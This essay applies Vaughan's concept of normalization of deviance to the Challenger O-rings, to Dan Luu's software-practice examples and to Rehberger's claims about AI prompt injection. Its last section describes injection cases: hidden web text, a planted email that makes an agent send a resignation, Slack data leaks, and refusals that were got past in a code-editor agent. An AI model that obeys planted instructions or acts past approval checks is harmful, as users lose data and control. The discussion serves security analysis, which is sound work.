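# Normalization of deviance in software engineering and AI prompt injection

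## What Vaughan meant by normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to accept as normal a condition that its earlier standard would have rejected. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan set out the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Two essays later applied it to software. In December 2015, the programmer Dan Luu used it to explain how technology companies come to see bad engineering practice as normal. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the AI industry has grown used to shipping products that an attacker can hijack with planted text. Vaughan's meaning is narrower than the phrase suggests, and whether the term fits either case depends on that meaning.

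### The O-ring record

The space shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters, each a stack of steel cases full of fuel. At every joint between cases, two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, kept the burning gas inside. The primary ring sealed the joint, and the secondary ring was a backup. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by former Secretary of State William Rogers, neither organization expected hot gas to touch the rings, much less burn them, so the original standard allowed no erosion.

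In a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown, Thiokol filled a case with pressurized water, and the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch. The company's analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol doubted that this mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought that leaving the design alone was unacceptable. In January 1978 his branch chief signed a memo Ray had written, which warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". A second memo followed a year later, but the design stayed the same.

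The first damage in flight came in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, when gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inch. NASA did not discuss the damage at its top-level review for the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the secondary O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as having no backup, which meant its failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA's rules required a backup, but headquarters waived that requirement three months later.

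### Five steps, repeated

Vaughan describes these years as a cycle. A sign of danger appears, officials formally acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle launches. If the shuttle comes back, the flight becomes part of the evidence for the next review.

Flight 41-B, in February 1984, shows a full cycle of normalization. Gas damaged primary rings in two joints, and Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still held. Marshall's report concluded that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches", and on March 30 the top-level review approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur. The original design had treated any burning of a ring as a fault, but burning was now acceptable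 as long as the ring lost no more than 0.090 inch. The loss tested in the laboratory was only about five and a half percent larger than that limit.

In January 1985 flight 51-C launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Soot blew past primary rings, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made the leakage more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". At headquarters the case for flying took up one page. It relied on limited exposure and on redundancy, which Marshall had struck off its list in 1982. It also cited the review held after 41-B, so the previous acceptance became the authority for accepting the new damage.

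The prediction then failed on flight 51-B, in April 1985, when the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring held but lost 0.032 inch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for six launches in a row.

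His reasoning had some basis. Engineers had concluded that the leak test before flight, at 100 pounds per square inch, was too weak to expose a faulty ring hidden behind the joint's putty, so they raised the pressure to 200. But Thiokol and NASA knew that higher test pressure blew holes in the putty, and that gas reached the rings through those holes. At the nozzle joint, erosion or leakage had occurred on 12 percent of flights when the test pressure was 50 and on 88 percent when it was 200. When Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that his criteria for flight had risen along with the damage, Mulloy agreed.

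By the original standard, every one of these flights should have stopped the program, but most looked like a small step from the previous flight, with a calculation to justify it.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the joint as it opened. In bench tests from the previous year, a ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

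According to testimony collected by the Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for flying. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who pressed the objection hardest, could not quantify his concern. Thiokol's people left the line for half an hour, during which Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the photographs and sketches again. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When Thiokol came back on the line, it recommended launching. The seals in a joint of the right booster failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members.

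The soot Boisjoly found was a weak signal, a warning that is easy to ignore because it is ambiguous or comes from someone with little standing. It was ambiguous partly because the managers compared only flights with damaged rings, which had launched at temperatures scattered between 53°F and 75°F. Nobody added the undamaged flights in time to see that there had been three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above, and damage on all four flights at 63°F or below.

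### What the concept requires

The case suggests four conditions for normalization of deviance: a standard already exists, a known anomaly falls short of it, officials repeatedly judge the anomaly acceptable, and they believe their own judgment. Vaughan said in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that conduct that looks deviant from outside "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

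At NASA, the hardware deviated from its design, and people handled the deviation by the book, with problem reports, calculations, readiness reviews and signed waivers. According to the magazine Astronomy's account of Vaughan's work, they followed every prescribed procedure. Popular retellings tend to describe workers who skip the checklist and get away with it instead. Even *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes people who repeatedly depart from standard operating procedures without suffering for it. That happens too, but it calls for a different remedy, because stricter enforcement can catch a skipped checklist but not a fault that the checklist already allows. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that adding rules is unlikely to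 be enough.

The rule-following was not perfect. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next management level up, and the Commission found that managers at that level apparently never learned of the one Mulloy imposed. Vaughan's point holds for the decisions to accept erosion, but less well for the reporting of launch constraints.

Production pressure, the demand for output on time and within budget, was one of two mechanisms that kept the cycle going. It discourages caution. NASA had picked Thiokol largely on cost, and on the eve of the launch Mulloy complained that Thiokol's limit could hold up flights until April. In Vaughan's account, such pressure usually changes what people regard as a good enough reason to stop, and seldom involves an order to take a risk. Lund's testimony is the clearest example. He said that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was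 ready to fly, but that night it found itself trying to show the opposite: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep signs of danger from reaching decision-makers, even without a cover-up. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall listed temperature as a concern, but headquarters received only that one-page chart, which did not mention temperature. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, later said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no backup.

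### Rival explanations

Three other accounts of how organizations fail are easy to confuse with Vaughan's. One is amoral calculation, in which decision-makers knowingly weigh a violation against its benefits and choose it. According to a summary of her book by Psych Safety, a training company, the press and the Rogers Commission had settled on this explanation, and Vaughan set out to refute it. In her account, the managers believed the ring would hold, rather than knowing it might fail and flying anyway.

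The sociologist Charles Perrow offered another account in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in complex, tightly coupled systems, where one failure spreads quickly to the next part, several small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow's term sounds similar to Vaughan's, but it describes nearly the opposite of what happened with Challenger, where engineers had known about the faulty part for years and had described in writing how it could destroy the vehicle.

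A single informed decision to accept a risk is not normalization either. In such a decision, someone with authority considers the original standard, judges that the benefit is worth the risk this once, and leaves the standard unchanged. The 1983 waiver alone might fit that description, but what followed does not, because Thiokol and Marshall kept citing the backup ring as a reason to fly long after NASA had declared that they could not count on it.

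### Did managers simply overrule the engineers?

The main objection to Vaughan's reading is that the record of the last night looks much like pressure from above. Boisjoly said that the recommendation against launching was unanimous, and that no engineer supported the launch before or after the recommendation changed. He had already written to Lund in July 1985 that a failure in one of the joints between cases would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". That autumn Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, told colleagues the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called the decision-making "a kind of Russian roulette".

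In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces, Vaughan answers Feynman directly. She writes that nobody was playing Russian roulette, and that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced both managers and engineers that it was safe to fly. She calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that on the night before the launch, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

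Her answer is convincing for the years up to early 1985. Boisjoly himself testified that the test data had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions. It is weaker for the final months, when some of the people who worked most closely on the rings no longer believed the risk was acceptable, and weaker still for the half hour in which Thiokol reversed its advice. But the original advice partly supports her. The engineers who wanted to stop the launch set their limit at 53°F, the temperature of flight 51-C, which was the coldest flight so far and had the blackest soot. They did not return to the original standard of no erosion.

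### The concept in other industries

In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) traced how the idea entered policy after NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and found that analogy had started its spread. People who borrow a phrase by analogy can leave behind the conditions attached to it, which is a reason to look closely at what later users found.

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases and kept 33 papers on high-risk industries, 14 of them on healthcare. For example, clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the anaesthetic has worn off, to free the operating room sooner. Train drivers have reinterpreted signals to stay on schedule, and on some routes they run under caution signals so constantly that the signals have lost their effect as warnings. Production pressure came up in 11 of the healthcare papers. Growing used to risk came up in only three, compared with eight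 of the nine papers on the energy and process industries. They also report that a new safety measure can make matters worse if people treat it as the solution and relax their earlier precautions.

None of this shows how common normalization is, or how often it ends in an accident. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector it covered, but the review doesn't support that claim. Sedlar's team found the papers by searching for the phrase and closely related terms, so they were bound to find the concept in them. Most of the papers were conceptual pieces, case studies or reworkings of accident reports. One person coded the papers, and nobody has tested the resulting model. The review does show that people in many industries recognize the pattern and find the term useful.

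### Terms from AI security

Applying the term to AI products requires a few more definitions. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train to predict text, and it takes instructions and data in the same stream of text. An agent is an LLM that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal, for example by running commands or sending email. Prompt injection is an attack in which text fed to an LLM application makes it follow the attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the text is in a web page, email or file that the system reads. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarize a soup recipe from a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to end with a joke about turnips. If the summary ends with the joke, the indirect injection has worked, and the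 user never saw the instruction. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program or agent can reach or damage. It would not prevent this injection, but an agent in a sandbox with no access to email could not send any, even if hidden text instructed it to.

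## Dan Luu's account of bad practice in software companies

In *Normalization of deviance*, Luu used outsiders' shock to identify bad practices. He would mention something that everyone at work considered normal, and the listener would be horrified. When friends described their own companies, he was shocked too. He concluded that people stop seeing what is wrong with their own workplace. Sophie Smithburg and Marc Brooker had introduced him to Vaughan's term, which he had never seen anyone use about software. He does not mention Vaughan or Challenger.

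### What shocked outsiders

At one employer, Luu's team worked for months without version control, the software that records every change to a program's code. He persuaded the team to adopt it, but he could not get people to run a build, which turns the code into a working program, before adding their changes to the shared copy, so the build broke several times a day. When he said that this hurt productivity, someone told him it was fine because it affected everyone equally. The company ranked its engineers against one another, so a problem that slowed them all down did not lower anyone's rank.

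Luu also knew of several companies that sold platforms other businesses relied on and had "two nines" of reliability, meaning that their services worked 99 percent of the time. That allows 87.6 hours of downtime a year, or more than three and a half days in which customers may have to stop work too. Three nines, or 99.9 percent, would allow less than nine hours.

Luu had measured one of these problems in an earlier post, *How often is the build broken?*, using the build records of 40 well-known open-source projects, a sample he thought favored reliable ones. Only eight had a working build 99 percent of the time, and 15 fell short of 90 percent. At every company where he had worked by then, 99 percent would have counted as bad. The most common response was that he must work with superstar programmers, because everyone breaks the build a few times a week.

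Luu traces such habits to a company's early days. A startup has almost nothing to lose, so he thinks its founders can reasonably focus on growth and neglect security and reliability. But the habits remain once the company is worth more than a billion dollars. Engineers who come from places with better practices try to fix things, and often leave when they fail. In a podcast interview, Ruby Rogues' *The Normalization of Deviance with Dan Luu* (2016), he added that the people who build the product usually get what they ask for, even when the engineers who keep it running object, because the product has provided all the company's value so far.

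### The @flaky library

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. According to Luu, most of the San Francisco Bay Area's billion-dollar startups that used the programming language Python also used @flaky, a library from the storage company Box that reruns such tests. When he asked current and former co-workers from three companies what it did, they all guessed that it reported a failure if any run failed, but companies used it to report a pass if any run passed.

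Suppose a real bug makes a test fail in 30 percent of runs, and each run is independent. If the library reruns a failed test once, it reports a failure only when both runs fail, which happens 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). With up to three runs, the figure is 2.7 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). On average, the first reported failure would come after about three builds without reruns, 11 builds with up to two runs and 37 with up to three. Under the rule the co-workers had imagined, two runs would have caught the bug 51 percent of the time.

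According to Box's documentation, the library retries a failing test once by default, which is the 9 percent case. An early version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, did the same. A programmer can also require more than one pass. If a test must pass twice in at most three runs, the chance of a reported failure rises to 21.6 percent.

Box presents reruns as an alternative to deleting or skipping unreliable tests. A test that catches a bug 9 percent of the time is better than no test. By default the library also prints a report on the flaky tests so an engineer can look into them, but the build passes whether or not anyone does.

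The harm from ignoring flaky test failures depends on how often those tests find real bugs. Haben (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, studied the testing system of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Flaky tests revealed more than a third of all regression faults, which are bugs that a change introduces into code that used to work. Methods for identifying flaky tests were 99.2 percent precise, but a team that used them to dismiss failures would have missed about 76 percent of those faults.

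### Factors borrowed from healthcare

To explain why people accept such practices, Luu draws on Banja's (2010) *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*. Banja defines a deviation as an outright violation of an operational rule, or a departure from one that unreasonably raises the risk to patients. In many of his examples, staff break rules they know, whereas Vaughan's engineers mostly followed theirs. Banja lists seven factors behind such deviations, and Luu finds a software parallel for six.

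Banja thinks the most common excuse for breaking rules is that they are stupid and inefficient. In one neonatal unit, a second nurse was supposed to watch whenever a colleague threw away leftover medicine, and to enter a password as proof. The nurses were busy and resented the suspicion, so they shared their passwords. Luu compares this to engineers skipping the steps for releasing a change safely, as happened before an outage of Microsoft's cloud in November 2014.

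Luu describes that case as skipped staging or testing, which is only partly right. According to Microsoft Azure's *Final Root Cause Analysis and Improvement Areas*, the company had tested the change for several weeks on part of the live system. It worked well there, so the engineer thought turning it on everywhere was low-risk and broke the rule that changes go out in small batches. Someone also turned it on for the wrong part of the storage service, where it exposed a bug that sent servers into an infinite loop. The main disruption lasted about five hours.

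Banja's next factor is that knowledge is imperfect and uneven, so newcomers can learn a bad practice as if it were the proper one. Luu's software example comes from the programmer Julia Evans. A new employee is appalled by what goes on, and longtime employees reply that they know and are concerned. The new employee gets used to it and gives the next newcomer the same answer.

People sometimes break a rule to help someone else. Banja describes a phlebotomist who tore the fingertip off her glove to feel a baby's vein and avoid sticking the child twice. In the second-worst outage Luu could think of, someone noticed that a database service was slow and sent a fix to every machine at once to spare customers the delay. The fix exposed a bug that took the service down worldwide.

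Others feel that a rule is meant for people less trustworthy than they are. Luu recalls that Facebook for a long time let all its employees see anyone's profile, and that engineers elsewhere felt insulted when their company restricted access to data.

Fear of speaking up is another factor. Banja gives the example of a doctor with illegible handwriting who turns nasty when nurses ask what he wrote, so they guess. Luu thinks friendly workplaces may be just as bad, because people there worry about seeming mean.

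Finally, leaders withhold or dilute bad news on its way up. The example in Luu's essay fits this poorly. A senior colleague admitted that Luu's proposal would make failure less likely, but rejected it because a failure would be more embarrassing. Luu gave a better example on Ruby Rogues, though it involves deliberate deception rather than structural secrecy. A friend at a large company kept his project alive by telling upper management that it would be finished the following week, when it needed another six months.

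Luu leaves out one factor, that the work itself and new technology can disrupt people's habits and their compliance with rules. He doesn't say why, though one of his footnotes describes an example that would have fit. Companies copied one another in building message queues, which pass tasks between programs, on the database MongoDB. The companies he knew that did this at scale found that it worked badly, but the public accounts came from their first, enthusiastic months.

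### What Luu thinks would help

Luu prefers enforcing good practices to urging people to follow them. In hospitals, he writes, signs about hand-washing save lives, but people who stand at the sinks and require others to wash save more. His software equivalent is code review, in which another programmer checks each change before it goes in. After the 2014 outage, Microsoft Azure changed its release tools to enforce the small batches. Enforcement is still limited by the rule being enforced. A tool that blocks every change with a failing test would still let the 30 percent bug through 91 percent of the time if someone had marked the test with @flaky.

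He also wants companies to change what they reward. Engineers tend to be promoted for launching features or fixing emergencies, and seldom for the maintenance that prevents emergencies. At what he calls large company A, a leader ordered better rewards for maintenance, then reviewed survey data, spot-checked decisions and gave feedback. Maintenance was still rewarded slightly less than other work, but people could do it without badly damaging their careers. At large company B, executives issued pronouncements, sometimes with a video and a compulsory multiple-choice quiz. Promotions still went mostly to people who launched new things, and engineers took the campaign as proof that management was out of touch. This is one employee's impression of two companies, but it suggests that when leaders order a change in incentives, someone needs to check whether the incentives have changed.

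Luu takes from Banja the advice to pay attention to weak signals, and his example is a newcomer's dismay. People listen when a vice president thinks something is wrong. A new engineer lacks that standing, and by the time she has earned it she no longer notices the problem. At company B, a third of the new hires in Luu's part of the organization had no account, no office or no computer when they arrived, sometimes for weeks or months. Luu told the Ruby Rogues podcast that he was mentoring a recent hire and noting whatever made the hire pull a face, but that his team was too busy to fix any of it. He called Banja's recommendations "incredibly hard to do", partly because companies promote optimists.

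According to Luu, almost every company he knew with good practices had reformed only after being embarrassed. He had heard that Google's engineers once tried to protect internal monitoring pages by adding a "z" to the end of their web addresses, which would stop only people who did not know to add it. After a few embarrassments, the people who wanted better security had the leverage to get it. In the interview he was less sure that story was true, but he told another, about a breach so bad that arriving employees had to leave their laptops in one pile and take replacements from another. Microsoft changed after several disastrous attacks on its software. Some employees still objected that the company had got to where it was in 2003 without wasting time on security, much as NASA had treated each safe return as a reason to keep flying.

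This pattern comes from companies that did reform, but Luu also knew of well-regarded startups where nearly everyone could still see nearly everything after one or even two bad security breaches. Embarrassment may help reformers win an argument, but it does not guarantee it.

### How well the term fits

Most of Luu's evidence is anecdotes about companies he does not name, so readers can't check it or tell how typical it is. But in the interview he said his employers had been a small startup, Google and Microsoft, and that he considered all three good places to work, so he was at least not generalizing from a few notorious firms. Readers can also check the build records, the behavior of @flaky and the Azure outage, which largely support his account.

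Some of Luu's cases break no safety standard. In one office, two managers had feuded for a decade and for years could not be in the same room. A project with a budget of several hundred million dollars waited months for purchases of a few hundred dollars. These are signs of a badly run company, but if they count as normalization of deviance, the term covers any bad practice that people tolerate.

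Luu's account of startups has a different weakness, which is that many of the companies he describes never had a standard for security or reliability to drift away from. They failed to adopt one as the stakes rose. An outsider's shock shows only that the company falls short of practice elsewhere, which may be a good reason to change but is not evidence of drift.

The flaky tests fit the concept much better. A team starts with the rule that every test must pass, a test fails for no clear reason, and someone marks that test in the code so that one pass in two attempts is enough. The team knows about the failure and has recorded that it accepts it, and everyone can still follow the rule that the build must pass. Luu told the Ruby Rogues podcast about a similar shift in his own work. A script he ran regularly produced 71 warnings, and he investigated only if the number rose to 72.

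The term soon spread to security, where it was used more loosely. In *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, published in January 2016, the security expert Bruce Schneier listed all seven of Banja's factors, pointed readers to Luu, and wrote that he saw the same factors "again and again in IT, especially in large organizations". He added that false alarms wear down a team's diligence, and admitted that he had no "magic solutions". He also defined the process as one in which flagrant violations become normal even though everyone involved knows better. A commenter, AlanS, objected that Vaughan had written a critique of such stories of misconduct, and that the conduct she described looked deviant only in hindsight. The objection is sound, and it also applies to parts of Luu's essay.

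Most research on the concept concerns physical danger. Sedlar and colleagues left out industries such as finance and retail because people there probably deviate for different reasons and face different consequences. The closest studies of software teams instead use the "broken windows" theory, which holds that visible disorder encourages more of it. *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt* (2022) describes an experiment on technical debt, meaning code shortcuts that make later work harder. According to the summary in *Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024), 29 developers extended software with either a lot of debt or a little, and existing debt made them more likely to add more. This is better evidence of cause and effect than Luu's anecdotes, but the experiment measured what the developers wrote, and Vaughan's concept also depends on what people come to believe is acceptable.

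Interviews and surveys come closer to that. In *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022), 335 professional developers ranked lost trust and wasted time as the worst effects of flaky tests. For *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), Habchi, Haben and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners. Three said that developers more readily introduce and accept flaky tests in a system that already has them, and one said that more flakiness also brought "greater acceptance of less than ideal test coverage".

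They also cite a figure from Google that helps explain why people stop investigating test failures. In 84 percent of the cases where a test went from passing to failing, the test was flaky. An engineer who dismisses a new failure will therefore often be right, and each false alarm makes the next failure easier to dismiss. One participant said her team found a set of flaky tests caused by memory problems when the failures appeared at the customer's premises. After a customer complained, she reran the test many times and reproduced the failure, which was a real bug.

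## Rehberger's argument about prompt injection, premise by premise

Johann Rehberger is a security researcher who looks for prompt injection flaws in AI products, reports them to the companies and writes about them on his blog, Embrace The Red. In August 2025 he published a report nearly every day in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. In *The Summer of Johann* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, called the series a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how widespread these flaws still were.

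Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* followed in December 2025. He uses Vaughan's term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of LLMs, especially in agents. This is much narrower than Luu's use. The argument comes down to five premises:

1. LLM output cannot be trusted, above all when an attacker can supply some of the text the model reads.
2. Security controls must therefore sit downstream of the model, where they check what it outputs.
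3. Vendors ship agents that act on model output without enough of these controls, often by default.
4. The vendors' own documents admit the danger.
5. Vendors carry on because no disaster has followed, and they take the absence of attacks for security.

### Trusting the output

Rehberger describes two routes to harm. In the first, a model makes a mistake with no attacker involved, such as inventing something or losing track of its instructions. In Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* (2025), he notes that an agent may use a tool nobody asked for, just to be helpful. In the second, someone attacks the model. Two weeks after the essay, OpenAI gave an example in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company had trained an LLM to attack the agent in its web browser, Atlas. In one test, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply,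 but an email the attacker had planted caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

An attack that works once on an AI agent may work on many of its users, because they all rely on the same model, whereas a scam that fools one employee may not fool the next. This difference weakens the obvious objection that employees also make mistakes and fall for scams, yet companies still let them send email. OpenAI also compares agents to people, and its stated goal is an agent that users can trust like a "security-aware colleague or friend". But it concedes that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". Better training can make hijackings rarer, but nobody can promise that a particular text will fail.

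A more capable model does not always help against prompt injection. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded!* (2025), Rehberger found Google's Gemini 3 exceptionally good at following instructions invisible to human readers.

### Controls outside the model

A downstream control is a security check outside the model that examines its output. Training makes a model less likely to request a harmful action, but an access check can block the action even if the model requests it. When Rehberger tested Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, the models often refused to run a suspicious command. He got past the refusals of Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that refusals are "suggestions, and not a security boundary".

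Vendors do build such boundaries. According to the launch text that Willison quoted, the agent in Atlas could not open other apps, read the computer's files or use saved passwords. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, also pointed to a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's accounts (Fortune, 2025).

An access check tests whether the agent may take an action, but not who prompted it. An assistant with permission to send email could therefore send a resignation letter that the user never asked for. Catching this usually requires a person to read the message before it is sent, and Rehberger doubts that people will keep reading. In the Windsurf post he admits that he dislikes approval dialogs and that many users will click through them, but he still considers them the best defense the industry has. He adds that he had earlier used "normalization of deviance" to describe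 users who learn to click "approve", whereas the essay shifts the blame from users to vendors.

Rehberger assumes that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing, so he wants developers to work out in advance what an attacker could do, run agents in sandboxes, give them only the access a task needs, and keep a person in charge of consequential actions. Most of these measures limit the damage from a hijacked agent rather than prevent the hijacking. They also make agents less useful. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass "Accept" prompt) in Antigravity?*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that having to click "Accept" each time the agent used a logging tool made "autonomous background workflows impossible".

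### What vendors ship

Rehberger's clearest case is Windsurf, another code editor with an agent. Users can connect it to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI systems tools. By default, Windsurf's agent used every connected tool without asking. Users could switch off individual tools but couldn't make the agent ask first. In Rehberger's demonstration, the agent copied a message from a private Slack channel to a public one.

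He reported this on May 30, 2025. Windsurf acknowledged the report a few days later but told him nothing about its status, so he published in August. The chief executive then contacted him to say that fixes were on the way. In September, Madhuri KY was still asking the company to let tools request confirmation before they act, in *Please add elicitation support to Windsurf/Cascade* (2025). *Windsurf Agent Security Risks* (2026), an August 2026 rating by the security vendor Adversa AI, still describes an agent that opens any web address without approval.

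Google had meanwhile paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's code, and in November 2025 it released Antigravity, based on that code. Rehberger found that the flaws he had reported in May were still there. He described five vulnerabilities, some of which let an attacker steal a developer's secrets or run programs on the developer's computer. By default, the model decided which commands were safe to run without asking. In Wiz's announcement for a talk he gave in 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2026), the argument centers on vendors who keep reintroducing known flaws while users bear the risk.

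The evidence extends beyond these two products. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* (2025) lists 29 posts from the Month of AI Bugs, on products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, GitHub and several smaller companies. The list shows that the problem is widespread, but Rehberger was looking for flaws, so his sample is not representative, and it does not show how often attackers succeed. Many vendors also fixed the flaws he found, as Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) acknowledges.

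Defaults also vary a good deal. Rehberger wrote that most other vendors let users decide, tool by tool, what an agent may do without asking. Under GitLab's instructions from December 2025, users must approve every MCP tool in each session unless they have approved it in advance. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before it edits files or runs most commands. Google's own defaults differ from product to product. According to Google's *Manage agent permissions* (2026), the agent in its Android Studio editor needs explicit consent for network access outside its sandbox.

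The premise is therefore true of some products but too broad as a claim about the industry. It also doesn't define "enough". On Anthropic's platform for developers, agents ask by default before using MCP tools but use the built-in tools without asking. That default could be reasonable in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable but reckless on a laptop that stores passwords.

### What the vendors admitted

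Rehberger quotes the vendors' own warnings, and most of them support him.

Microsoft's warning is the plainest. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) warned in October 2025 that planted content could override an agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". The support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) repeats the sentence, which was still there in June 2026. The accompanying advice has become milder. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* (2025), Microsoft first told people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". The later version recommends that they read the information and understand the implications. The feature is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on, but doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

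The OpenAI passage is weaker evidence than Rehberger suggests. In *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, the company recommends caution where a business needs "heightened compliance and security controls", but it mainly cites a lack of certifications, audit logs and administrative controls, and does not mention prompt injection. The warning people saw when they started agent mode would have been better evidence. According to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025), it said that attackers might break the safeguards and "take actions as you on logged in sites". OpenAI went further in its December post, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

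The page for businesses was still up in July 2026, but by then OpenAI was retiring the browser. OpenAI set August 9, 2026 as the browser's last day and moved the browser agent into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, 2026). It did not attribute the change to safety concerns.

In September 2025, Anthropic let Claude create files and reach the internet. Anthropic warned in its announcement that this "may put your data at risk" and told users to monitor chats closely, as Ars Technica reported in *Claude's new AI file creation feature ships with deep security risks built in* (2025). eSecurity Planet's *Claude's File Feature Poses Security Risks* (2025) cites the complaint that such advice is "outsourcing the problem", but also lists limits Anthropic had set, including sandbox isolation for enterprise customers. Anthropic was still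 giving similar warnings in mid-2026, when its instructions for Cowork, a Claude agent that can work in a browser, "strongly" advised against using the browser for anything involving sensitive information.

Google's response to reports about Antigravity was less consistent. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* (2025) reported that Google warned new users of the risks while recommending settings with minimal oversight. According to AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), one researcher who reported a flaw learned that it was expected behavior or a known issue. Yet Willison's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (2025) noted that Google's page for bug reporters listed data theft and code execution as problems the company was working to fix.

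Google has since tightened the product. The forum user who wanted to skip the "Accept" button was complaining about an approval step that Antigravity lacked at launch. A reply in Erick_Joseph's thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* (2026) describes a June 2026 version that, in strict mode, asks before opening sensitive folders. Serious flaws continued to turn up between launch and that version. OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026) records one from April that let attackers escape the sandbox and run their own code. Google fixed it after researchers disclosed it.

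These warnings complicate Rehberger's argument. A company that publicly warns of a danger still recognizes it, so the warning looks more like informed acceptance of a risk than normalization. OpenAI sees itself this way, and writes that being "clear-eyed about that tradeoff is part of building responsibly".

The Challenger record partly answers this objection, because NASA also put the danger in writing, and the paperwork made it easier to keep flying. A danger can still be normalized if a written warning takes the place of a repair. Microsoft and Anthropic also ask users to judge and accept a risk that the companies understand far better, and a user who clicks past a warning has hardly made an informed decision.

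A company's actions after the warning are better evidence than the warning itself. In Microsoft's first preview, turning the feature on gave agents access to six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. By December 2025, newer builds asked for consent by default and let users set the permission separately for each agent, although a single choice still covered all six folders. The change is small, but it goes in the opposite direction from the one Vaughan described.

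### Whether a standard existed

Normalization of deviance requires an earlier standard, such as NASA's original one that O-rings should not erode. Nothing Rehberger cites shows that an AI company once had a rule against agents acting on unchecked output and then relaxed it. Agents were new, and Windsurf seems to have lacked an approval step from the start, much like the startups in Luu's essay.

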